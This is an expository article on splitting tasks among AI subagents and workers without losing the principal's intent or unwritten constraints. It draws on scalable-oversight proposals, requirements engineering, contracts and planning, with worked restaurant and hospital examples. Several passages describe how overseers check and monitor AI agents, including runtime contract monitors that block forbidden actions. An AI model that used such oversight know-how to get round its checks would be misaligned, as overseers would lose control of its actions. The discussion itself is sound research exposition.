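# Splitting a task into subtasks without losing its intent or its safety

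## Why tasks are split, and what can go wrong

Task decomposition means dividing work into smaller pieces, giving each to a separate worker, and combining the results. Companies and ministries have long worked this way. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may also let people check work that they could not check as a whole. Nobody has a general method for splitting tasks safely. Every piece can be acceptable on its own while the combined result is not what anyone wanted.

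*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city that has to compare two designs for a public transport system. The comparison is the *task*, and the city is the *principal*, the person or body for whom the task is done and whose intent counts. One worker estimates what each design would cost, another assesses how well each would serve different groups of passengers, and a third looks for risks. Each job is a *subtask*, a part of the task that a worker (a person or an AI system) receives with its own instructions. The *decomposition* is the full set of subtasks, their order and how they depend on one another. For instance, a worker has to forecast the number of passengers before anyone can say whether the trains will be full.

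*Recomposition* is the procedure that turns the workers' answers into an answer for the city. It requires value judgements, as Christiano and colleagues point out, because somebody must decide how much extra cost a better service justifies and which risks the city can accept. The *overseer* is whoever judges the work, either a person alone or a person with help from AI. The principal may also be the overseer, but often someone else does the checking.

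### Two reasons for splitting

People split a task either because the worker cannot do the whole of it or because the overseer cannot judge the whole of it.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a research tool that divides a search among several AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop). When asked to identify the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 share index, a single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed. A lead agent that divided the search among several others found the answers. On Anthropic's own set of research questions, the divided system did 90.2% better than the single agent. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and each agent has its own window, so several agents can take in more. However, some of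 the gain probably came from using more text. Such systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, and in a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The overseer's difficulty is clearest when the worker has no trouble with the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training an AI to write a fantasy novel. The AI writes the whole book, but a person has to read all of it before telling the AI whether it was any good. Here it makes sense to split the evaluation and leave the writing in one piece: one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and another follows how the characters develop. Other tasks are too hard for both the worker and the overseer. Christiano and colleagues call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither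 perform it nor understand it well enough to judge an AI's performance. Their examples are economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

Tasks that are hard to do are often hard to oversee too, but splitting a task can help the worker without helping the overseer. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal AI agents in which the coordinating agent receives each helper's result but none of the reasoning behind it. The paper presents this as an advantage because the coordinator's context stays small however hard the subtasks are. But an overseer who sees only what the coordinator sees gets finished answers and no new way to judge them.

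Splitting a task can also create more subtasks than people can review, even when a competent engineer could check each one quickly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code.

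Small, separate steps are convenient for an overseer to check, but Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

### Scalable oversight and two proposals from 2018

*Scalable oversight* means finding ways to supervise AI work that is too hard or too long for a person to judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two standard definitions: using limited human oversight effectively in training (Amodei and co-authors, 2016) and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and co-authors, 2022). Many of the proposed methods split a task that people judge badly into subtasks that they judge better, have people check those, and use the verdicts to judge the whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the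 UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe this approach but consider it unclear whether it works for research tasks without clear criteria of success. Some subtasks will still call for difficult judgement, and correct findings can produce a wrong conclusion if someone combines them as though they were independent. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the methods for agents in real use, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

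Two proposals from 2018 used task splitting as a method of alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their principals intend. One is *amplification*, which combines a person with several copies of an AI assistant to make a stronger overseer. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the assistant X. To answer a question, H asks a useful subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, H answers the original question. X is then trained to produce that answer by itself, and the improved X assists H in the next cycle. At the start X answers at random and H does all the real work; later H mostly coordinates. *AGISF Week 4*, a teaching text from a 2023 course, illustrates the scale with somebody who knows no physics and must answer a question about supersymmetry. This person has a hundred assistants, each of whom has fifteen minutes and may have a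 hundred assistants in turn. Proponents hope that well-meaning assistants directed by a well-meaning person will form a system that is also well-meaning, but this needs a separate argument.

Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as it did from ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments could not show whether people can split real problems, as the researchers acknowledged. The trained X also does not keep to the split, and may learn to solve the problem in one piece by quite different means. This resolves the worry about efficiency, but it also removes the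 intermediate steps that an overseer could have inspected in the finished system.

The other proposal, *recursive reward modelling*, splits the evaluation. In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates an AI's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI learns by trial and error to earn high predicted ratings. In Leike and colleagues' version, a person rates the first agent unaided, that agent then helps the person rate the second, the second helps with the third, and so on. For the novel, the person would rate a draft using the helpers' notes on plot, grammar and character. The scheme assumes that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. The evaluation must also cover every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. If no helper checks for plagiarism, for example, training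 does not discourage it. Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes grow in the next.

### Splitting in everyday use

AI agents have begun to split tasks routinely, mostly to help the agents doing the work. A *subagent* is an AI agent that receives a subtask from a coordinating agent and works in its own context. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) calls subagents a core component of agent design. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) observe in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that a user can enable them with one sentence in Codex and Claude Code, the programming tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. In their experiments, that sentence let the coordinating agent decide how many subagents to start, how to divide the work and how to combine the results, so no person chose how the task was split.

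Subagents help less than their popularity might suggest. Lyu and colleagues asked agents to build whole programs from a specification and scored them on hidden tests. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. Hard tasks gained more. On one, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests, and the same model with subagents passed 77%. But a single agent reached 75% when told, in one sentence, to probe the original program before writing anything. Most of the advantage on that task seems to have come from extra checking, which does not require splitting the task. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% without that instruction, and subagents added 2 points. Anthropic similarly reports that, among its business customers, a single agent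 with suitable instructions frequently did better than a design with many subagents. It still recommends subagents in some cases, such as when several jobs can run in parallel or when one agent's context grows so full that its performance drops.

A subagent's knowledge of what the principal wants depends on what the coordinator passes on. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which agents turn mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. Subagents in that project cannot see the coordinator's conversation and work only from the instructions, notes and files they receive. Relying on the coordinator in this way caused problems in Anthropic's research tool, whose lead agent at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated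 each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

### A table for dinner

Better instructions would have helped there. They do not help when the subtasks are already right and the mistake lies in how the coordinator combines them. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, illustrate this with an agent that has to book a restaurant to suit everyone in a group. It has three subtasks at its disposal: ask one guest for his or her preferred restaurants, find a restaurant that satisfies everybody, and book a table at a given restaurant. Assume that each works perfectly. In simplified form, one way to combine them is this:

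```
for each guest:
    ask which restaurants the guest likes
    write down the answer
find a restaurant that is on every list
book a table there
```

And here is another:

```
for each guest:
    ask which restaurants the guest likes
    for each restaurant on that list:
        book a table there
find a restaurant that is on every list
```

Suppose four guests name three restaurants each, and only one restaurant is on all four lists. The first program makes one booking. The second makes twelve, four of them at the same restaurant, and only then works out which restaurant is on every list.

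Each of the twelve bookings is correct on its own, because the booking subtask received the name of a restaurant and reserved a table there. Both programs use the same three subtasks, so an overseer who examined the subtasks in isolation would approve them for both. The assumption that fails here is that if the solutions to the subtasks accord with human values, the complete solution will too. Mai and colleagues call this *part-to-complete generalization*, and their own plan for training an AI to split tasks depends on it. They expect it to hold to some extent and want researchers to measure how far.

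The dinner example is an illustration, not an experiment, and anyone who reads the second program will spot the superfluous loop because the program is only five lines long. But when people split a task because the overseer cannot take in the whole, checking only the parts leaves out how they are put back together.

Anyone relying on a split therefore needs to check more than the parts: whether the combined result achieves the goal, whether that goal is the one the principal meant, and whether any worker, or all of them together, did something impermissible on the way. The second program passes the first check, because the group ends up with a table at a restaurant that everyone likes. The second check is needed because instructions rarely contain everything that matters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "Buy me new shoes", which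 carries unspoken conditions about size, budget and timing. The friends may likewise have assumed that dinner would be affordable. The third check covers the eleven unneeded reservations, which keep tables from other diners and may cost the group money. Nobody had told the agent not to make them, but the rule against it is a *constraint*, something the principal wants respected however the worker reaches the goal, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

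## What makes a decomposition sound

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to achieve before anyone builds it. They routinely split large goals into smaller ones, and they have an exact definition of a correct split. Contract-based design and automated planning have exact definitions too. Together, these definitions cover much of what makes a decomposition sound, but all three start from a goal that somebody has already written down.

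### Subgoals that entail the goal

KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a method for refining a system's goals step by step. It distinguishes goals from domain properties (van Lamsweerde, *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*). A *goal* is a statement of what should be true, for example that a train's doors stay closed while it moves. A *domain property* is a statement of what is true regardless of what anyone wants, for example that a train is moving if and only if its speed is not zero.

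Let G be a goal, G₁ to Gₙ the subgoals into which an engineer splits it, and Dom the known domain properties. The subgoals correctly refine G if three conditions hold:

```
completeness:   {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G
consistency:    {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false
minimality:     {every Gⱼ except Gᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G     for each i from 1 to n
```

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so the right side is true whenever everything on the left is true. Completeness means that achieving all the subgoals is enough to achieve G, provided the domain properties hold. Consistency means that the subgoals don't contradict one another or the domain properties. Completeness is useful only with consistency, because a contradiction entails everything. Minimality means that if the engineer drops any subgoal, the rest no longer suffice.

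Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, give the example of a pump that must run whenever the water in a mine is too high. They split this goal into three: a detector registers the high water, a controller then switches the pump on, and the pump runs when its switch is on. Each split creates a *proof obligation* to show that the subgoals entail the goal. Engineers keep splitting until a single agent (a person, device or program) can take responsibility for each subgoal. Subgoals assigned to the environment become assumptions, which the software cannot enforce. For example, the mine can flood if the pump's motor burns out, even if the control program works correctly.

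Missing subgoals are easy to overlook. Van Lamsweerde considers a train that has to move from one block of track to the next. The full pattern has three subgoals, though two seem to be enough: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train with a "go" signal moves on. In the pattern, C stands for "the train is on its block", D for "the signal is at go" and T for "the train is on the next block". ◇ means "at some point from now on", and C W T means that C continues to hold unless T becomes true.

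```
C ⇒ ◇D         the signal will turn to go
C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T     with the signal at go, the train will reach the next block
C ⇒ C W T      the train stays on its block unless it reaches the next one
---------
C ⇒ ◇T         the train will reach the next block
```

The third line guarantees that the train either reaches the next block, which is what we need to prove, or stays where it is for ever. If it stays, it is still there when the signal turns to go, and it then moves to the next block by the second line. Without the third line, the train might roll back before the signal changes, and the second line would no longer apply.

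Van Lamsweerde traces goal-refinement patterns to Darimont and van Lamsweerde's *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (1996). Each pattern is proved once, and engineers reuse it by filling in their own conditions.

A correct refinement guarantees the goal only if the domain properties are true. Consistency does not ensure this, because a false assumption can be consistent with everything else on the list.

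### Parts that rely on their surroundings

In contract-based design, each part has its own list of assumptions. The approach suits car and aircraft makers, whose suppliers build parts separately for somebody else to assemble. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that designs often go back and forth between companies because the customer described the conditions of use incompletely. The customer may have left out how often other components fail, or which resources the new part will share with them.

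*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines a *behaviour* as one complete way events could unfold. It defines a *contract* as a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours the part may assume of its environment and G is the set of behaviours it guarantees. The part fulfils the contract if the resulting behaviour is in G in every environment that meets A, and it has no obligations in environments that don't.

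One contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′. Two contracts combine as follows, where ¬ means "all other behaviours":

```
C₁ ∥ C₂  =  ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),  G₁ ∩ G₂ )
```

The combination of two subtasks, C₁ ∥ C₂, delivers the guarantees of both, and the outside world only has to supply the assumptions that the subtasks do not supply to each other. A split of the task C into C₁ and C₂ is correct if C₁ ∥ C₂ refines C. Any worker who fulfils C₁ and any worker who fulfils C₂ will then together fulfil C, even if they never communicate.

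The formula catches a mistake that is easy to make in ordinary language. Suppose a host hopes to see both Anna and Ben at dinner. Anna promises to come if Ben comes, and Ben promises to come if Anna comes. A promise counts as kept if its condition fails, so G₁ ∩ G₂ contains the evenings when both come and the evenings when neither does. The combined assumption is that at least one of them comes. Unless someone else ensures this, both can stay home without breaking a promise. Two AI agents that each wait for the other's output can get stuck in the same way.

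Incer and colleagues also define the *quotient*, which is the specification of a missing part. Suppose a car maker has an engine and wants to know what the rest of the car must do. The rest may assume whatever the driver and the engine supply, and it must provide what the engine needs and ensure that the whole car meets its specification.

AI researchers have begun to use contracts to divide work among agents that learn. In one game from Klukas and Neary's *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), a rook, a knight and a king hold down coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The procedure starts with a diagram of the task's states and events. It produces a small three-state diagram for each event, and running these diagrams together reproduces the original exactly. Separately trained agents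 succeeded in every final test on three benchmarks, and comparable methods needed 7 to 11 times as much training time. However, someone has to supply the diagram of the whole task, and idle agents must not interfere with working ones. The game's rules meet the second requirement by letting several pieces share a square and keeping idle pieces where they are.

### Plans that can be carried out in detail

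A split can be correct in outline and still fail when workers fill in the details. Planning researchers met this problem in programs that first solve a simplified version of a task and then add the details it left out. A simplification has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the detailed task can be solved, every solution to the simplified task can be extended into a detailed solution without being revised. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee this property and that a program can check quickly.

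A decomposition has the downward refinement property if every plan that solves the simplified problem can be developed into one that solves the full problem. Suppose someone moving house uses a floor plan to put the wardrobe in the bedroom and the piano in the study, without yet considering the width of the doors. If the property holds, any arrangement that works on the floor plan can be carried out. If it fails, the movers may discover during the move that the piano won't fit through the study door. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call the property a strong requirement that real problems often fail to meet, so they also analyse planning in terms of the probability that a simplified plan can be carried out.

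With this property, a coordinating AI agent could choose how to split the task at the start and would never have to reconsider. Where the property fails, some subagent will receive a subtask that it cannot do as instructed, and it must report back or improvise. Even where the property holds, it ensures only that some detailed plan reaches the goal, and that plan may use a lot of resources or do damage on the way.

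### What all three leave out

Each notion preserves the goal as written. Van Lamsweerde acknowledges this for KAOS, where a set of requirements is complete only relative to the identified goals and known domain properties. Engineers can treat a written constraint as another goal, and KAOS has categories for safety, security and cost. The difficulty is with constraints that nobody wrote down, such as the friends' assumption that dinner would be affordable.

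Minimality can even exclude a constraint. Suppose the goal is "book a table that suits everyone" and an engineer adds the subgoal "make no unneeded bookings". The other subgoals already entail the goal, so the new one is redundant under the definition. The engineer can keep the constraint only by writing it into the goal, and so has to notice the need for it before splitting the task.

Written constraints also need separate treatment. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier methods for combining learned skills covered reaching a destination but not avoiding bad places on the way. Their example is a truck with hazardous cargo that must stay out of certain neighbourhoods. They distinguish two policies for when every route crosses an unwanted area. One reaches the destination while passing through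 as few unwanted areas as possible. The other avoids the areas marked as worst, even if that means taking a long detour or not reaching the destination. A principal who states only the destination leaves the choice between these policies open.

Some constraints can be checked only by comparing a system's runs with each other. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) describes a device that receives a secret bit and a public bit and must produce an output without revealing the secret. Suppose the specification requires only that the output equal the public bit. A device that runs only when the two bits are equal satisfies it, because each run is permitted, yet anyone who sees the output knows the secret. Ordinary contracts cannot rule out this leak because they apply to each run separately. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) lists symmetry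 and robustness among the properties that also require comparing runs. A rule that like cases be treated alike needs comparison too, since a reviewer cannot tell from one person's file whether someone in the same situation fared better.

### A working definition

There is no standard definition of a sound decomposition that covers both the goal and the unwritten constraints. The following one combines the three notions and adds what they lack. A decomposition, together with its recomposition, is sound if it meets four conditions:

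1. Completeness: if every worker completes the assigned subtask and the stated assumptions hold, the combined result achieves the goal.
2. Preservation of constraints: no worker who follows the instructions for a subtask breaches a constraint, written or unwritten.
3. No harmful interaction: the subtasks do not undermine one another's assumptions, and together they do not breach a constraint that each respects alone.
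4. Checkability: the overseer can tell whether each worker has done the subtask properly, and whether the recomposition is right.

Let S₁ to Sₙ describe the completed subtasks, R the recomposition, D the stated assumptions and K all of the principal's constraints. The first three conditions then ensure that

```
{S₁, …, Sₙ, R, D} ⊨ G ∧ K
```

The assumptions also have to be compatible with everything else on the left, for the same reason as in KAOS. Conditions 2 and 3 both concern K, but they are separate because an overseer has to look for the two kinds of breach in different places. An overseer can see from the subtask itself that an instruction makes a worker do something impermissible. The twelve restaurant bookings fail condition 3, which an overseer can see only in the recomposition.

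Minimality is absent. A redundant subtask wastes effort, but it may also be the one that protects a constraint or double-checks a result.

Checkability is the one condition a split can fail and still turn out well. But people who split a task to oversee it need a way to know whether it turned out well. Whether a split is checkable depends on who oversees it. For example, a surgeon can judge a treatment plan that a hospital manager cannot.

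### A hospital waiting list

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 patients waiting for planned operations. About 250 people join the list each month and surgeons operate on about 250, so its length stays the same. The director asks an AI to cut the list by a third within a year, to 2,000. She does not mention two requirements that she takes for granted: patients who still need an operation must keep their places, and the hospital must always have four beds free for emergencies.

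Suppose first that the AI has one worker write to every patient to ask whether they still want the operation, and a second worker remove everyone who has not answered within two weeks. The AI assumes, from past mailings, that at least a third will not answer. If 1,100 patients fail to reply, the list shrinks to 1,900 and the director gets the number she wanted. The split is complete, and a clerk can easily check both jobs. But it fails to preserve the constraints, because the second worker's instructions also require removing patients who have moved house, cannot read the letter or are too ill to reply.

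One could also say that the split fails on completeness, because the director wanted people treated rather than names deleted. Whether a requirement is a goal or a constraint depends partly on where someone chooses to write it down. Either classification is fine, as long as the requirement appears in one of the two places.

A second split asks two surgical teams to plan extra operations. Each team finds room for ten more a week, or 1,000 between them over fifty working weeks. The ward has twelve free beds and must keep four for emergencies. Each plan fills six beds, and each team checks that its own plan would leave six free. When both plans run, no bed remains. All the extra operations take place and the list reaches 2,000, but emergency patients wait in corridors. Either plan would have been harmless alone, so the harm comes from combining them.

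For the third split, the AI uses a statistical model to score how much each patient would gain from surgery. Doctors then offer physiotherapy to the 1,000 patients with the lowest scores, and all of them accept. Suppose the scores are right and these patients do as well as they would have done with an operation. The list falls by a third, nobody loses needed care, and the physiotherapists have enough capacity. But the scores combine hundreds of measurements, and it may take years to learn whether a patient would have done better with surgery. This split fails on checkability because the director can confirm that 1,000 patients changed treatment but not that they were the right ones.

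A better split uses some of the same ideas:

- One worker writes to every patient and telephones those who do not answer. A patient leaves the list only after confirming that he or she no longer wants the operation.
- A single planner timetables the extra operations for both surgical teams and may use eight beds in total. Six beds allow ten operations a week, so eight allow about thirteen, or 650 in fifty weeks.
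- Another worker offers places at a partner hospital, which has agreed to treat up to 350 patients, to those who have waited longest. A doctor approves each transfer.
- A clerk counts arrivals and departures every month and tells the director if more than 250 people join the list.

The 650 operations and the 350 places add up to 1,000, so the split reaches the target even if nobody leaves the list in reply to a letter. It assumes that arrivals stay at 250 a month, that the ordinary operations continue and that enough patients agree to travel. Nobody loses a place without consenting, and the eight-bed limit leaves four beds for emergencies. A reviewer can check the telephone records, the bed timetable and the doctors' approvals separately. The split meets all four conditions given the director's two constraints, but it may still fail if she has a third that nobody has thought of.

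### What can be verified in advance

Completeness is the easiest condition to verify beforehand, at least when somebody has stated the goal and the subtasks formally. Van Lamsweerde compares three ways of doing it. A theorem prover can establish the entailment, but it needs an expert user and gives no real clue when it fails. A catalogue of proven patterns needs less skill but helps only where a pattern fits. The third method is to have a program search for a counterexample, a course of events that makes this formula true:

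```
G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G
```

Any such course of events achieves every subgoal but misses the goal. In the incomplete train example, the search found one in which the train returned to the previous block, which pointed to the missing subgoal. But the program checks only a limited number of objects and steps, so it can find errors but can't show that there are none.

For the hospital, the same check is simple addition. But nobody can prove in January the assumption that 250 people a month will join the list until December, so the better split includes a monthly count.

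Interactions between subtasks can be checked in advance if someone has identified where they occur. The simplest case is a shared budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that the resources a coordinator allocates to subtasks not exceed those of the parent task. This check would have revealed the bed shortage in the second split before anyone was operated on, since the split needed twelve beds and only eight were available. The formula for combining contracts extends the check to other kinds of dependence, but only for quantities that the contracts mention. If neither surgical team lists beds among its assumptions, the combined contract contains no conflict. There is also a theorem that individually safe parts can be unsafe together.

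Where advance proof is impossible, the overseer can still watch for breaches during the work. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a system that uses fixed rules to check an AI agent's actions against contracts and block forbidden ones, so the same actions always get the same verdict. In their example, the contract allows the agent to assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and requires it to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the system can identify whether the service or the agent failed. They describe the work as a first step towards combining such contracts across agents.

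A program can enforce only some rules by blocking an action. It can stop a removal that would violate "Remove nobody who has not confirmed", but it can't enforce "Telephone everyone who has not answered" this way, because the call might still come at any moment before the deadline. Xiao and colleagues' system treats such an obligation as pending and reports a failure only when the session ends without the required action. For the hospital, the subtask of making the telephone calls therefore has to be finished before the first removal.

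To test checkability before relying on a reviewer of telephone records, the hospital could add some false entries and count how many the reviewer catches. A high catch rate would be evidence that the reviewer can catch similar errors, and weaker evidence that the reviewer can catch other kinds. This test is unavailable for the third split because nobody knows which scores are wrong.

Preservation of constraints is the hardest condition to verify, because it covers constraints that nobody has stated. KAOS offers a way to search for what could defeat a goal, but not for the constraints themselves. Engineers suppose that a goal has failed and ask what could have caused the failure. They call a possible cause an *obstacle*. An obstacle must be sufficient to defeat the goal given the domain properties, consistent with those properties, and something the environment can bring about. Applying this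 procedure to the goal "every patient who still needs an operation keeps his or her place" could well turn up the old address, the unreadable letter and the patient too ill to reply. But someone has to write that goal down before the search can begin, and the director never did. Van Lamsweerde also stresses that a list of obstacles is complete only relative to what people know about the domain.

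## How the purpose of a task gets lost in its subtasks

The director in the hospital example knew what she wanted but left part of it unsaid. A principal's purpose can also get lost when someone divides up a goal before the principal has settled it, or when a worker receives instructions without the context that explains them. The subtasks may also cover the task's topic but leave out the question the principal asked. As with the dinner bookings, an overseer who checks only the subtasks may approve them all.

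### Dividing a goal before it is settled

A task can't be completely split into subtasks without a goal, and Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often turn to an AI before they have one. Somebody who asks for an essay may have a subject but no argument yet, and would normally find the argument while outlining and drafting. An AI that writes the whole essay at once chooses the argument, structure and tone for them. Jo and colleagues call this a "Fantasia interaction", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. The user may have to redo work that the AI did too early, or may be pleased with a result that doesn't serve their longer-term aims. The first draft may also narrow the options the user considers, even if better ones exist.

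Jo and colleagues write about AI assistants in general, but splitting a task can do the same damage faster. Suppose a town council has an empty building and asks an AI to plan "something for young people". The coordinating agent has one worker estimate the cost of a sports hall, another look for coaches and a third draft the safety rules. The coordinator has thereby decided that young people need sport. The council might have preferred a music studio, but it receives three good reports that only cover a sports hall.

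Often the principal has a definite goal but describes it vaguely. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well language models identify that goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's goal.) In one example, a simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but starts with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides for itself when it has enough information to start work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, only one of which is right. Guessing would put the right task first about 7% of the time. When the request was vaguest, fourteen models on average put the right task first in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of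 programming tasks.

Lack of skill at the tasks themselves does not explain these results. When the shopping tasks came with a full description, all fourteen models scored between 81% and 88%. Dai and colleagues also gave each model a score for identifying the task:

```
score = 1 − (rank of the right task − 1) / 14
```

The score is 1 if the model ranks the right task first and 0 if it ranks it last. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81 on shopping, where the models were about equally skilled. In the other two settings, skill at the fully described task explained 43% and 50% of the differences in score between models. Models that identified the task well in one setting also tended to do so in the others, even after Dai and colleagues allowed for skill. Identifying a task therefore seems to be a partly separate ability from doing it. Dai and colleagues did not ask the models to split tasks, but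 a coordinator that does excellent work could presumably still divide the wrong task, and all its subagents would then work on the wrong task.

Some models started work too soon. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, began after about two turns in every setting. People asked better questions. In 50 sessions with five products, people playing the assistant identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. With so few sessions, that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. But when Dai and colleagues gave the models the people's conversations, the median model's success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. This suggests that the models had more trouble asking the right questions than drawing conclusions from the answers.

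Training can help. After reinforcement learning on the shopping tasks, a small open model named the right product 23.6% of the time, up from 15.2%, and the share of cases in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53% to 19%. The second change matters more for splitting, because an uncertain coordinator has a reason to ask before it hands out work. All the models in the study date from the first half of 2026 or earlier and ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so newer ones may do better.

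In these tests a right answer exists from the start, and the simulated user reveals it bit by bit. Jo and colleagues object to that assumption, which they find in most research on clarifying questions. The council would have to look at several uses for the building before it had a preference that a question could bring out. Jo and colleagues want an AI to work out how far the user's thinking has progressed, and to offer questions and alternatives early on and finished work later. They tried two existing training methods on a set of everyday scenarios and read the results. One often produced polished text before the user had made the important decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help.

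Asking takes the principal's time, and Jo and colleagues concede that many users prefer quick answers. They describe the choice as keeping the following sum as small as possible:

```
expected harm from acting on a misunderstanding  +  λ × cost of asking for more context
```

The designer chooses λ, the weight given to the user's time and patience. Jo and colleagues point out that an agent that sends emails or makes purchases can do irreversible harm. This makes the first term larger, so it is worth asking more questions before dividing the work. Nobody has a general way to measure that term, and Jo and colleagues argue for this approach but don't test it experimentally.

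### Instructions without their context

A coordinator that knows the goal still has to decide how much of it to pass on. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researches a topic on the web and later edits a file. By the time it starts editing, it may have lost a formatting requirement from the original request or the evidence it found during the research. The finished file then lacks material the agent had already collected.

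Missing context can also make a worker draw a wrong conclusion from a correct observation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report a possible example in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked people to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and compared their answers with the preference of the person who had the conversation. In this case, that person had asked whether any studies had found bad effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the person had seen "in the movie you watched".

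Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, split the comparison into smaller questions. It answered with complete confidence that the message didn't mention a film and that the first reply, which did, contained an invented or irrelevant reference. It therefore chose the other reply, and so did all three people who saw its answers. Three people who worked without the model chose the reply with the film, as the person in the conversation had done.

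The judges saw only the latest message, and the film had probably come up earlier. If so, the model answered the first small question correctly but got the second wrong, treating a detail missing from the message as one the chatbot had made up. Shi and colleagues caution that an error of reasoning can't be proved here without the missing conversation. But a subagent that works only from a coordinator's instructions is in the same position as these judges.

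### The question that no subtask asked

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether splitting helps people to answer questions that an AI finds difficult. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose questions on which it had little confidence in its own answer. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini divides the question into subtasks.
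2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. A person answers every subtask on which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may also correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into one final answer.

Xu and colleagues recruited laypeople online and gave each question to about three of them. Each question produced an average of 8.86 subtasks (including pilot rounds), and about one in five of these went to people. Xu and colleagues set some questions aside to tune their methods and used the remaining 122 for the test. The table shows how many of these the majority of raters answered correctly without help, how many GPT-5-mini answered correctly alone, and how many were answered correctly after splitting.

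| Dataset | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | After splitting | Change from people alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +18 |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | +10 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2.2 |
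| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −41.7 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −57.1 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −16.7 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −100 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | −5.7 |

The samples are small. The 18-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles, and the overall fall from 43 to 36 could also be chance. The reasons for the successes and failures are more informative than the percentages, and Xu and colleagues read the individual splits to find them.

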